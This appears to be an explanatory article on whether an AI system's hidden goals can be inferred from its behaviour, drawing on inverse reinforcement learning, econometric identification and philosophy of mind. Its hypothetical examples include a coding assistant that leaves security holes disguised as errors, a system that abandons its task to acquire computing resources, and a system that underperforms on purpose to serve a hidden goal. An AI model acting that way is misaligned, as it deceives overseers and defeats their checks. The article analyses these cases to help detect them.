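# Can an AI system's hidden intentions be identified from its behaviour? Identifiability, exclusion of alternatives and worst-case error

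## What does it mean to identify a hidden intention?

Identifying a hidden intention means inferring from an AI system's behaviour a goal that cannot be observed directly. This matters for AI safety because a system can behave as its developers want while pursuing a different goal, and the difference may show only when conditions change. Machine learning researchers study this inference as inverse reinforcement learning. Econometricians faced a problem with the same structure much earlier, when studying supply and demand, and much of the precise vocabulary comes from them. Philosophers of mind debate the more basic question of whether there is always a fact about what an agent intends.

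In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs or actions, given what it observes. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, describes a goal by assigning each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. An observer who watches long enough can reconstruct the policy, at least for the kinds of situation that came up. The reward function is latent, meaning the observer never sees it and has to infer it.

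### A robot and two boxes

In a hypothetical example, a robot in a storeroom faces two boxes in every trial and picks one. During training, the box it picks is always red, heavy, nearer the door and on the left, while the other is blue, light, further away and on the right. An observer wants to know what the robot is trying to pick and considers four candidates: the red box, the heavy box, the box nearer the door, or the box on the left. These candidates form the observer's hypothesis class.

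Each goal can be written as a reward function that gives 1 to a box with the right property and 0 to a box without it. In every trial, all four functions give 1 to the box the robot picked and 0 to the one it left, so they all predict the same picks. Hypotheses that predict the same observations under a given set of tests are observationally equivalent. The identified set contains every hypothesis consistent with everything observable, and here it has four members however many of these trials the observer sees. An observer who starts by giving each goal a probability of one quarter will still give each one quarter afterwards, because every goal predicted every pick with certainty.

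A goal is identifiable when the identified set contains only that goal. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the definition on which statisticians roughly agree: different values of the unknown quantity must always produce different distributions of data. For goals, this definition needs an exception for rewards that differ only in their units. A robot that gets 10 points for a red box behaves exactly like one that gets 1 point, so the two should count as having the same goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the agent still acts the same way in every possible environment. A goal can therefore count as identified even if the identified set also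 contains restatements of this sort. Red and left are different goals, because a robot with one and a robot with the other would behave differently as soon as a red box stood on the right.

Identification is partial when behaviour narrows the candidate goals without singling one out. This happens with the box robot if the observer adds the four opposite goals (blue, light, far, right) to the list. The first trial eliminates all four opposites, and later trials eliminate nothing.

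The answer also depends on which goals the observer lists as candidates. An observer who thought only of colour would list red and blue, rule out blue at once, and conclude that the goal is red. That conclusion follows from the list, but it could be false because the list may omit the true goal. A longer list creates a different problem, because many more goals can fit. Suppose the robot gives each of the four properties a numerical weight. The picked box then scores the sum of the four weights and the other box scores 0, so any weights with a positive sum fit the training record. For example, the robot could mildly dislike red (minus 1) but still pick the red box because it likes the left side more (plus 2). Infinitely many goals fit the record in this way, and the four simple ones were chosen for convenience.

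### Too little data, or the wrong data

Everyday uncertainty about an agent's motives usually comes from having seen too little of its behaviour. A fifth hypothesis, alongside the original four, is that the robot has no goal and in effect tosses a coin. After one trial this is still plausible, since a coin toss had a one in two chance of producing the observed pick. After ten trials, the chance that coin tosses would have produced all the observed picks is 1 in 1,024. An observer who began by giving the five hypotheses equal probability now gives the coin about 0.02% and each of the four goals just under 25%. More trials reduce this kind of uncertainty, but even another ten thousand of the same kind would not help the observer choose among the four goals.

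Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, distinguishes non-identifiability from a shortage of data by asking what one would know with unlimited data of the type one has. If the quantity would still be unknown, it is not identifiable, and no statistical method can recover it from that type of data. The study of identification therefore logically comes before estimation. Lewbel describes a case from 1915, in which the economist Philip Wright examined what others took for a demand curve for pig iron. It sloped upwards, as if buyers wanted more iron at higher prices, and Wright pointed out that it was a supply curve. Each recorded price and quantity marks a point where supply and demand cross, and shifts in demand had traced out the supply curve. More records of the same sort would have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve without revealing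 the slope of demand.

The same holds for goals. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that when two reward functions induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Data of another kind can help. For the robot, that means pairs of boxes in which the four properties no longer go together, which are easy to make by repainting. Other situations are harder to stage. Lewbel remarks that an experimenter who varies the temperature learns about outcomes only at temperatures the experiment can reach. Similarly, if developers cannot safely or convincingly create the situation that would separate two goals, the goals remain observationally equivalent in practice.

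### Goals, intentions and beliefs

The discussion so far has used "goal" and "intention" interchangeably, which is often harmless, but they differ. A goal is what the agent values, while an intention belongs to a particular act: it is an outcome that is a reason for the act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds a causal definition on this idea and illustrates it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knew the car would be destroyed but did not intend it. A guarantee of the money would have given him a reason to leave the garage alone, but a guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would not have. Similarly, if the robot's goal is to pick up something red, picking up something heavy is a side effect that happens every time but is never why the robot acts. An observer has difficulty telling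 the reason from its side effects because they occur together in every trial.

Intentions also depend on beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss another case, a standard one in philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by that act, since he had no idea who the pedestrian was. Similarly, suppose the robot values heavy boxes, cannot weigh them, and falsely believes that red boxes are the heavy ones. It will reach for red boxes wherever it sees them. An observer who thinks its goal is to get red boxes will predict its behaviour perfectly until someone corrects the belief, and badly after that. Because behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs, an inference about one always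 rests on an assumption about the other.

### An inner state or a pattern?

If the robot's goal really is red, what kind of fact is that? Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes two opposed answers for beliefs, and the same choice arises for desires and intentions. On the realist answer, having a belief is like having a virus. It is a matter of fact about the inside of the agent, and outsiders can make good guesses about it, but a sufficiently good look inside would settle it. On the interpretationist answer, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and the verdict depends partly on what the person judging is interested in.

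Dennett thinks it is a mistake to choose. He instead offers a method of prediction called the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on them. On his account, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and whether the method succeeds is an objective question. A lectern does not qualify, because we already know it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

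Dennett's remarks on thermostats amount to an argument about identification. A simple thermostat has a state that one could describe as the belief that the room is too cold. If the same device is connected to a water tank, the state concerns the water level instead. As the device is given eyes, some facts about geography and the means to buy its own fuel, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one remains, though Dennett adds that it is never unique in principle. The box robot in training is close to the simple thermostat, since it has one kind of choice to make and at least four interpretations fit it.

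The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson both asked how an interpreter could work out someone's mind from scratch, but they start from different evidence. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines an interpreter who has all the physical facts about a man named Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and must derive his beliefs and desires. Lewis specifies that these facts include causal and counterfactual dependences, so the interpreter knows what Karl would do as well as what he does. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson's interpreter has less evidence, limited to what is available to someone who does not understand the speaker's language and has no detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs or intentions. This interpreter must therefore work out meanings and beliefs together. Dennett's view, at least as Wallace reads him, also covers possible behaviour,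 because it takes beliefs to be real patterns in a system's behavioural dispositions.

For a realist, non-identifiability is just ignorance. Something in the robot's circuits makes it seek either red or the left side, so one answer is right. Watching the robot doesn't reveal which, but examining its circuits might.

For someone who thinks intentions are patterns in behaviour, it matters whether possible behaviour counts or only actual behaviour. If only actual behaviour counted, and the robot never met a mixed pair of boxes, "red" would be no truer a description of its goal than "left". If possible behaviour counts too, the robot already has a disposition to take one box or the other when red stands on the right. The four goals are then four different facts, and an observer who has seen only the training trials cannot tell which goal the robot has, just as the realist supposes. The two views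 disagree about interpretations that remain equally good across all possible behaviour. A realist can insist that one of them is still the true one. Davidson, quoted in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature, neither of which is truer than the other.

Dennett considers that comparison too mild. He describes two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who use different schemes to predict what a woman named Ella will do. The schemes agree on most of her behaviour but disagree on some of it, in the extreme case on whether she will take her own life. Each interpreter wins some of the disputed bets and treats his losses as noise, and the wins show no pattern that either could use to improve his scheme. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which scheme describes Ella's real beliefs. Jerry Fodor, whose position Dennett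 calls "industrial-strength Realism", takes beliefs to be things in the head, so one scheme could be right even if nobody could tell from outside.

Hidden intentions remain worrying on the pattern view, because two interpretations with equally good records can predict different acts when it matters most, and the act is real even if there is no deeper fact about the intention. Dennett wrote in 1981 that radically different interpretations of equal merit are a negligible prospect in practice, but he restricted the remark to human beings. Whether it extends to AI systems is an open question. Their behaviour can be as varied as a person's, which counts in favour. But people interpreting one another can rely on a principle of charity, crediting the other person with roughly the desires they would have in that person's place, and that assumption is in doubt when an AI system may have a hidden goal.

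### The worst case

When the evidence is consistent with several goals, an observer can still guess one and ask how wrong the guess could be. The worst-case error of a guess is the largest error it could have under any hypothesis that the evidence leaves open. In symbols, if *I* is the identified set and *e*(*g*, *h*) is the error of guessing *g* when the truth is *h*, the worst-case error of *g* is the maximum of *e*(*g*, *h*) over all *h* in *I*.

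Suppose the observer guesses red, and the robot moves to a second storeroom where separate coin tosses decide which box of each pair is red, which is heavy, which is nearer the door and which is on the left. If the goal is red, the observer predicts every pick. If it is any of the other three, the observer gets half of them wrong. With equal weight on the four goals, the average error is three quarters of one half, or 37.5%, and the worst-case error is 50%. In a third storeroom, where the red box is always on the right, the worst-case error is 100%, because a robot that seeks the left side never picks the red box.

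Average error is sensible to compute for many purposes, but it depends on the weight given to each candidate goal, and the training trials left the observer's starting weights unchanged. Another observer, who began with 97% on red and 1% on each rival, would calculate an average error of 1.5% in the second storeroom from the same evidence, instead of 37.5%. The difference comes from the starting weights, not the robot. Averages also often fail to support the kind of claim made about safety. A developer who states that a system will not take some dangerous action is making a claim about the goal the system actually has, so the evidence does not support the claim if even one surviving candidate would take that action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies this standard to agents that act "as if" they had beliefs and goals. It rules out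 a decision only if there is a single alternative that the agent would judge better under every internal model that fits the observations.

The objection to this reasoning is that it can prove too much. Suppose the list includes a robot that picks red boxes until a certain Tuesday and smashes them from then on, along with a version for every later date. Some version will always fit the data collected so far, so the worst-case error never falls. Any worst-case claim is therefore relative to a hypothesis class, and leaving a candidate off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Choosing the list takes the same kind of judgement that an average hides in its weights, but critics can at least read the list and propose additions.

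A safety claim does not always require identifying the goal itself. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) also define identifiability for a function of the unknown quantity, which is identifiable if it has the same value for all observationally equivalent candidates. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity in a learnt reward does no harm where every compatible reward function leads to the same outcome. Under all four goals, the robot will not take the blue box on the right if it is offered the same two boxes as in training, so the observer can be certain of this without knowing which goal it has. But the four goals lead to different predictions about whether the robot will carry off a red box that someone has put on the right because the contents are dangerous.

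## When do different goals produce the same behaviour?

The box robot made one choice per trial, and its choice did not affect the next pair of boxes. Most agents act in sequence, so one action determines which choices come next. An agent may then take an action because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to something rewarding, and the action looks the same either way. Different goals can therefore produce the same behaviour in many more ways.

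In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an environment and a policy, and searches for the reward function that the policy optimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed this problem for Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*.

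### Working backwards from a policy

Suppose a robot moves between a dock and a shelf. At each step it can stay or cross to the other, and both actions always work. An observer sees it cross whenever it is at the dock and stay whenever it is at the shelf. The discount factor is 0.9, and for now the reward depends only on where the robot ends each step.

Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh use, the policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

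(*P*π − *Pₐ*)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the rewards of the states, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*π and *Pₐ* are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows the policy. The first bracket is the difference between the next-state probabilities under the policy and under *a*. The inequality therefore holds when no departure from the policy would increase long-run value. For the robot, it requires only that the reward at the shelf be at least as high as the reward at the dock.

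A reward of 1 at the shelf and 0 at the dock meets this condition, but so do 5 and 0, −2 and −3, and 0 and 0. Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three sources. First, a constant reward, such as 0 and 0, makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. Second, rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere changes the numbers but not the goal they represent. Third, the same behaviour can be optimal under rewards that represent different goals. For example, the robot might have a third place to go, a loading bay one step from the other two. If it always heads for the shelf, the shelf has the highest reward, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it would prefer the bay to the dock.

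Amin and Singh call the ambiguity about the bay and the dock experimental, because a different environment, such as one with the shelf blocked, could remove it. They call constant rewards and changes of units representational, and regard them as unavoidable but mostly superficial. But a constant reward makes an agent indifferent. Unlike the coin-tossing robot of the previous section, an indifferent agent can break ties in any way, including the way an agent with a real goal would act, so no experiment can exclude indifference. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that have goals. Their definition of success therefore lets an algorithm give any answer when the true reward is constant.

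### Rewards that cancel out

Once rewards can depend on where a step begins as well as where it ends, even the robot with two places has goals that look very different and produce the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a technique called reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide learning. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential. Then, for each step from *s* to *s*′, add

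γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward. Over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. The term left at the end shrinks to zero because of discounting. This leaves only −Φ(*s*₀), and the agent cannot change its starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the best policy stays the best.

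In the robot example, the reward is 1 for a step ending at the shelf and 0 for a step ending at the dock. The potential is 10 at the dock and 0 at the shelf.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Dock to shelf | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Shelf to shelf | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Shelf to dock | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

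Under the original reward, going to the shelf and staying there is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from either place. Spending one step at the dock first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the wrong action reduces the value by 1. Under the shaped reward, the best policy is worth 10 from the shelf and 0 from the dock. At the shelf, staying yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and crossing yields 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. At the dock, crossing yields −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 and staying yields −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The wrong action still reduces the value by 1 in both places.

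The robot goes to the shelf and stays there. Someone who read only the shaped reward might think its goal is to stay at its dock, since it gains 9 points by going to the dock and loses 9 by leaving. But later losses offset the 9 points gained, because the robot loses either 1 point per step for as long as it remains at the dock or a large amount at once when it leaves.

If a designer adds a bonus of 2 for crossing to the dock but no penalty for leaving it, the optimal behaviour changes. From the shelf, shuttling back and forth is then worth about 15.3, against 10 for staying, so the robot shuttles forever. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and rescaling by a positive factor are the only changes to a reward that are certain to preserve optimal policies.

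### Agents that choose with some randomness

An optimal agent reveals which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes the worse action gives away more, because it will do so more often when the difference is small. A common model of such an agent is entropy regularisation. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. It then takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

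π(*a*|*s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/λ),

where *V*(*s*) is the value of being in *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* there and choosing in the same way afterwards.

With λ = 1 and the original reward, the robot goes to the shelf (or stays there) 73.1% of the time and to the dock 26.9% of the time. If the shelf were worth 2 instead of 1, the robot would choose it 88.1% of the time. An observer who knows λ can therefore tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 2, which is impossible with an optimal agent. If λ is unknown, the observer can't tell them apart, because doubling both λ and the reward does not change the behaviour.

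One might hope that probabilities this detailed would settle the whole reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that they do not. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and choose any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function for which the policy is optimal in the entropy-regularised sense and *v* is the value function:

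*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*)*v*(*s*′) + *v*(*s*).

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *T* gives their probabilities. Taking logarithms in the choice rule gives λ log π = *Q* − *V*. Since *Q* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, solving for the reward and writing *v* in place of *V* gives the formula. Proving that an arbitrary *v* becomes the value function of the new reward takes more work. Cao and colleagues show that the largest gap between the two is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

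The robot example can be used to check the formula. Under the original reward, with the entropy bonus included, both places have a value of 13.13. The logarithms of 0.731 and 0.269 are −0.313 and −1.313. Putting *v* = 13.13 for both places into the formula gives −0.313 − 0.9 × 13.13 + 13.13 = 1 for steps to the shelf and −1.313 − 0.9 × 13.13 + 13.13 = 0 for steps to the dock, which is the original reward. Lowering *v* at the dock by 10, to 3.13, changes the reward for crossing from the shelf to the dock to −1.313 − 0.9 × 3.13 + 13.13 = 9, and the reward for crossing back to −0.313 − 0.9 × 13.13 + 3.13 = −9. Staying at the shelf has a reward of 1, and staying at the dock has a reward of −1. This is the shaped reward from the table, and it produces the same probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9% as the original.

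Setting *v* to 0 everywhere gives a third answer, *f* = λ log π. This reward penalises the robot less for what it does often and more for what it does rarely. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some chance, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is the robot's goal. Cao and colleagues note that many standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect treat the value function as constant, which tacitly assumes that the agent is myopic and cares only about the immediate reward. This assumption is harmless for the robot with the original reward, because it can reach the shelf in one step from either place, so neither place is better than the other. For a robot with the shaped reward, the same method would fit the data perfectly but return the wrong answer.

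With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The policy fixes only *n*(*k* − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one value of *v* per state. Observing the agent for longer does not reduce this number, but observing it in several environments can, as a later section explains.

### When the ambiguity does harm

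How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the identified set for the three most common models of behaviour in the field: the optimal agent, the entropy-regularised agent and the Boltzmann-rational agent. Like the entropy-regularised agent, the Boltzmann-rational agent favours better actions without always taking them, but it values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards.

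For the two random models, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and what Skalse and Abate call *S*′-redistribution. *S*′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. The identified set is larger for optimal agents, because one can choose a new value function and then set the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best, no matter how much worse the other actions become.

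This ambiguity is mostly harmless in the environment where the observer learnt the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the agent follows one of the random models, all compatible rewards rank every policy in the same order there. If the agent is optimal, all compatible rewards have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently, as with the bay and the dock. Both results assume that the agent chooses in the way the model describes, and the next section examines that assumption.

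Neither guarantee holds if conditions change. Suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The discount factor can be read as the probability that the robot is still running after each step, so this could represent a robot that now expects to be switched off soon. With the original reward, it still goes to the shelf. With the shaped reward, the additions no longer cancel. Each step still adds 0.9Φ(*s*′), but the Φ(*s*′) subtracted on the next step is now discounted to 0.5Φ(*s*′). The remaining 0.4Φ(*s*′) is worth 4 points for every step that ends at the dock, against 1 point for the shelf, so the robot goes to the dock and stays there.

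A change in how actions work can do the same. In the original environment, the robot's attempts to leave the dock never fail, so a reward function can assign any number of points to a failed attempt, even 1,000, without affecting the robot's behaviour. Now suppose a wet floor makes one attempt in ten fail. If failing earns 0 points, the robot still goes to the shelf and stays there, but if failing earns 1,000, it returns to the dock every time it reaches the shelf, for another chance to fail.

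Skalse and Abate show that such cases are unavoidable. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that actions affect what happens next. They also measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks how much an agent could lose by optimising the wrong one. After either change, two rewards that fit the observed behaviour can be as far apart as the scale allows, no matter which policy was observed or how small the change is.

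That conclusion depends on a hypothesis class with no limit on the size of rewards. When γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the leftover at the dock is 0.01 times the dock's potential, so the robot changes course only if that potential exceeds 100. An observer could rule this case out given good reason to think that no reward is that large. The robot's behaviour could not provide that reason, though, because under the original conditions potentials of 0 and 100 produce the same behaviour.

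### Differences that never matter

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) identify which changes to a reward never affect optimal behaviour when a person brings the same underlying reward θ to many tasks. Each task has its own known reward *R*, and the person acts to maximise θ + *R*. In their example of driving, θ covers principles such as courtesy towards pedestrians, and *R* might reward parking the car. Their first proposition is that two underlying rewards, θ and θ′, lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant.

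This is stricter than the earlier result of Amin and Singh, which counted rescaling as harmless too. Rescaling matters here because of the task reward. Suppose one robot gets 1 point for each step that ends at the shelf and another gets 2. With no other reward, both go to the shelf. If a task reward also gives each robot 1.5 points for every step that ends at the dock, the first robot goes to the dock and the second stays at the shelf. Multiplying the whole reward by two would change nothing, but multiplying only θ changes its size relative to *R*.

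To expose any difference between θ and θ′, the proof sets the task reward to *R* = −θ′. An agent with θ′ then has a total reward of zero in every state, so every policy is equally good for it. An agent with θ has a total reward of θ − θ′. Unless that difference is the same in every state, this agent prefers some states to others, and one can build an environment in which it has to choose between them. Some policy is then optimal for θ′ but not for θ. Amin and colleagues attach rewards to single states and keep the discount factor fixed across tasks. Potential shaping does not arise in their setting, apart from adding a constant, because it normally makes a reward depend on the states both before and after a step.

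Rescaling a hidden goal matters when the AI system also has an assigned task. If the developers know how much the system values the task, the scale of the hidden goal determines how much of the task the system would give up to pursue it. For example, two systems might both value acquiring computing resources, but one might acquire them only when this doesn't interfere with its task, while the other abandons its task to get them. The previous section treated 10 points and 1 point for a red box as the same goal, which is correct only if red boxes are all the robot cares about.

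### Language models

The formula of Cao and colleagues also applies to language models if one treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the next state is certain. When a model draws the next token at random from its full distribution, every token has some chance of being chosen, as the formula requires of a policy. Any model sampled this way, however its developers trained it, therefore behaves exactly like an entropy-regularised optimiser of each of infinitely many reward functions, including the logarithm of its own probabilities.

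The ambiguity is large because there is one free value for every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of two tokens. Cao and colleagues also study tasks of limited length in which the reward does not change over time, and find conditions under which an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. One condition is that there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. A growing text cannot meet this condition, because after five tokens the model cannot be in a state that has six.

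An observer can reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on complete responses and that there is no discounting. When one adds up the formula over all the tokens of a response, the free values in the middle cancel, in the same way as the potentials did. This leaves

reward of the response = λ log(probability of the response) + a constant for each prompt.

The rewards of different responses to the same prompt are then fixed relative to one another. But they contain no more information than the probabilities they came from, and they can't be used to predict responses to a new prompt. For that, the observer has to describe the reward by features that apply across prompts, such as accuracy or agreement with the user. If the users in all the observed prompts hold true opinions, a reward for accuracy and a reward for agreement can fit the responses equally well, just as red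 and left did for the box robot.

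## Can a goal be told apart from a belief or a mistake?

An observer can infer a reward from behaviour only with a rule that connects the two. The previous section assumed that the agent either always chose the best action or chose better actions more often according to a known formula. Real agents also make mistakes and hold false beliefs, so a mistake, a false belief or a different goal can explain the same act equally well.

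A hypothetical coding assistant leaves a security hole in 2 of every 100 programs. It may want to write secure code and occasionally make a mistake, want to leave holes and usually fail, or want to leave only as many as reviewers will attribute to error. An observer who knew exactly how the assistant behaves in every situation could predict each hole without choosing among these explanations. The choice matters when developers make the assistant more capable, because mistakes should become rarer, but an assistant that wants to leave holes will get better at it.

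### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed this problem for a machine that tries to learn what a human wants, but the mathematics is the same when a human observes a machine. They divide the agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π.

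The robot from the previous section crosses from the dock to the shelf and stays there. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the policy with the most long-run reward | 1 for each step that ends at the shelf |
| Picks the policy with the least long-run reward | −1 for each step that ends at the shelf |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else |
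| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything |

Most people would describe the robot by the first pair. In the second, the robot hates the shelf but always chooses the actions that serve its preferences worst, so it ends up there anyway. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so every pair has an opposite that fits just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. If the robot's reward is for doing exactly what it does, it never makes a mistake. If that reward is reversed, everything it does is a mistake. If the robot only follows a fixed rule, it has no preferences, so nothing it does can count as a mistake.

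In fact any reward function can go in the right-hand column. The proof takes one line: pair the reward with a planner that ignores it and always returns π. The identified set therefore contains every reward function there is. Watching a perfectly rational agent in new environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward, but that doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward can return the right behaviour in every environment. The same gap appears in a Bayesian calculation. The probability of the policy given a reward is a sum over planners,

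P(π|*R*) = Σ P(π|*R*, *p*) P(*p*),

and it has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is.

A policy chosen without knowing the reward can fall far short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about this shortfall, called regret, that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, there is a possible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose someone must choose between two boxes, each worth between −1 and 1 points. The largest possible regret is 2 points, from taking a box worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Someone with no idea which box is better can toss a coin, which gives an average regret of 1 point in that case, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

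### Choosing the simplest pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not eliminate perverse robots. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Any fitting pair can be turned into the policy by adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy can be turned into any of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the reward and do this", by adding a few symbols, so these pairs are always close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both planner and reward also takes only a few symbols, so a reasonable pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

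Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only people's choices, so a reasonable pair has to add which part of each choice was a mistake. People disagree about that across cultures, and even with their own earlier opinions, so any particular verdict adds information that isn't in the behaviour.

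The conjecture could fail, though. For example, the shortest description of a chess program may well be a search for winning moves plus a reward for winning. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that description and a few more symbols, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. Even a very complex reasonable pair can be the shortest way to generate a policy, if that is how the policy actually came about. This may be true of people, and of AI systems that training has given a goal.

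Even so, simplicity would favour the right pair only narrowly. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so 10 extra bits, little more than one typed character, make a pair 1,024 times less probable. But program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for minimising and a long one for maximising, the simplest account of the chess program could be that it tries to lose and always fails. An observer would need a reason to trust one language's program lengths over another's to within a few characters.

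Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy does. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can split the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

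### What an observer can add

In practice, researchers restrict the planners they consider. If they assume that the agent is rational apart from random noise, they exclude all the degenerate pairs, and only the ambiguity described in the previous section remains. But errors are often systematic, and an observer who expects only random noise will interpret a consistent mistake as a preference.

A somewhat larger class can include specific biases. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred biases such as hyperbolic discounting together with preferences. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward of *r* points after *d* steps is worth *r*/(1 + *d*) now. An agent that discounts this way prefers 2 points now to 3 points one step later, which are worth 1.5. If both rewards move four steps further away, the 2 points are worth 0.4 and the 3 points are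 worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the 3 points. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because each step of delay multiplies both values by the same γ. An observer can therefore use behaviour to distinguish the two planners, provided that the rewards stay the same and the observer has already ruled out stranger planners.

Another option is to learn the planner on tasks where the reward is known, then use it where the reward is hidden. Shah and colleagues (2019) studied learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, as Skalse and Abate report, found significant practical difficulties. AI developers have an advantage here because they can give a system thousands of tasks with known scores. But the method assumes that the system plans the same way on both kinds of task, which is false if it deliberately performs badly when doing so serves a hidden goal.

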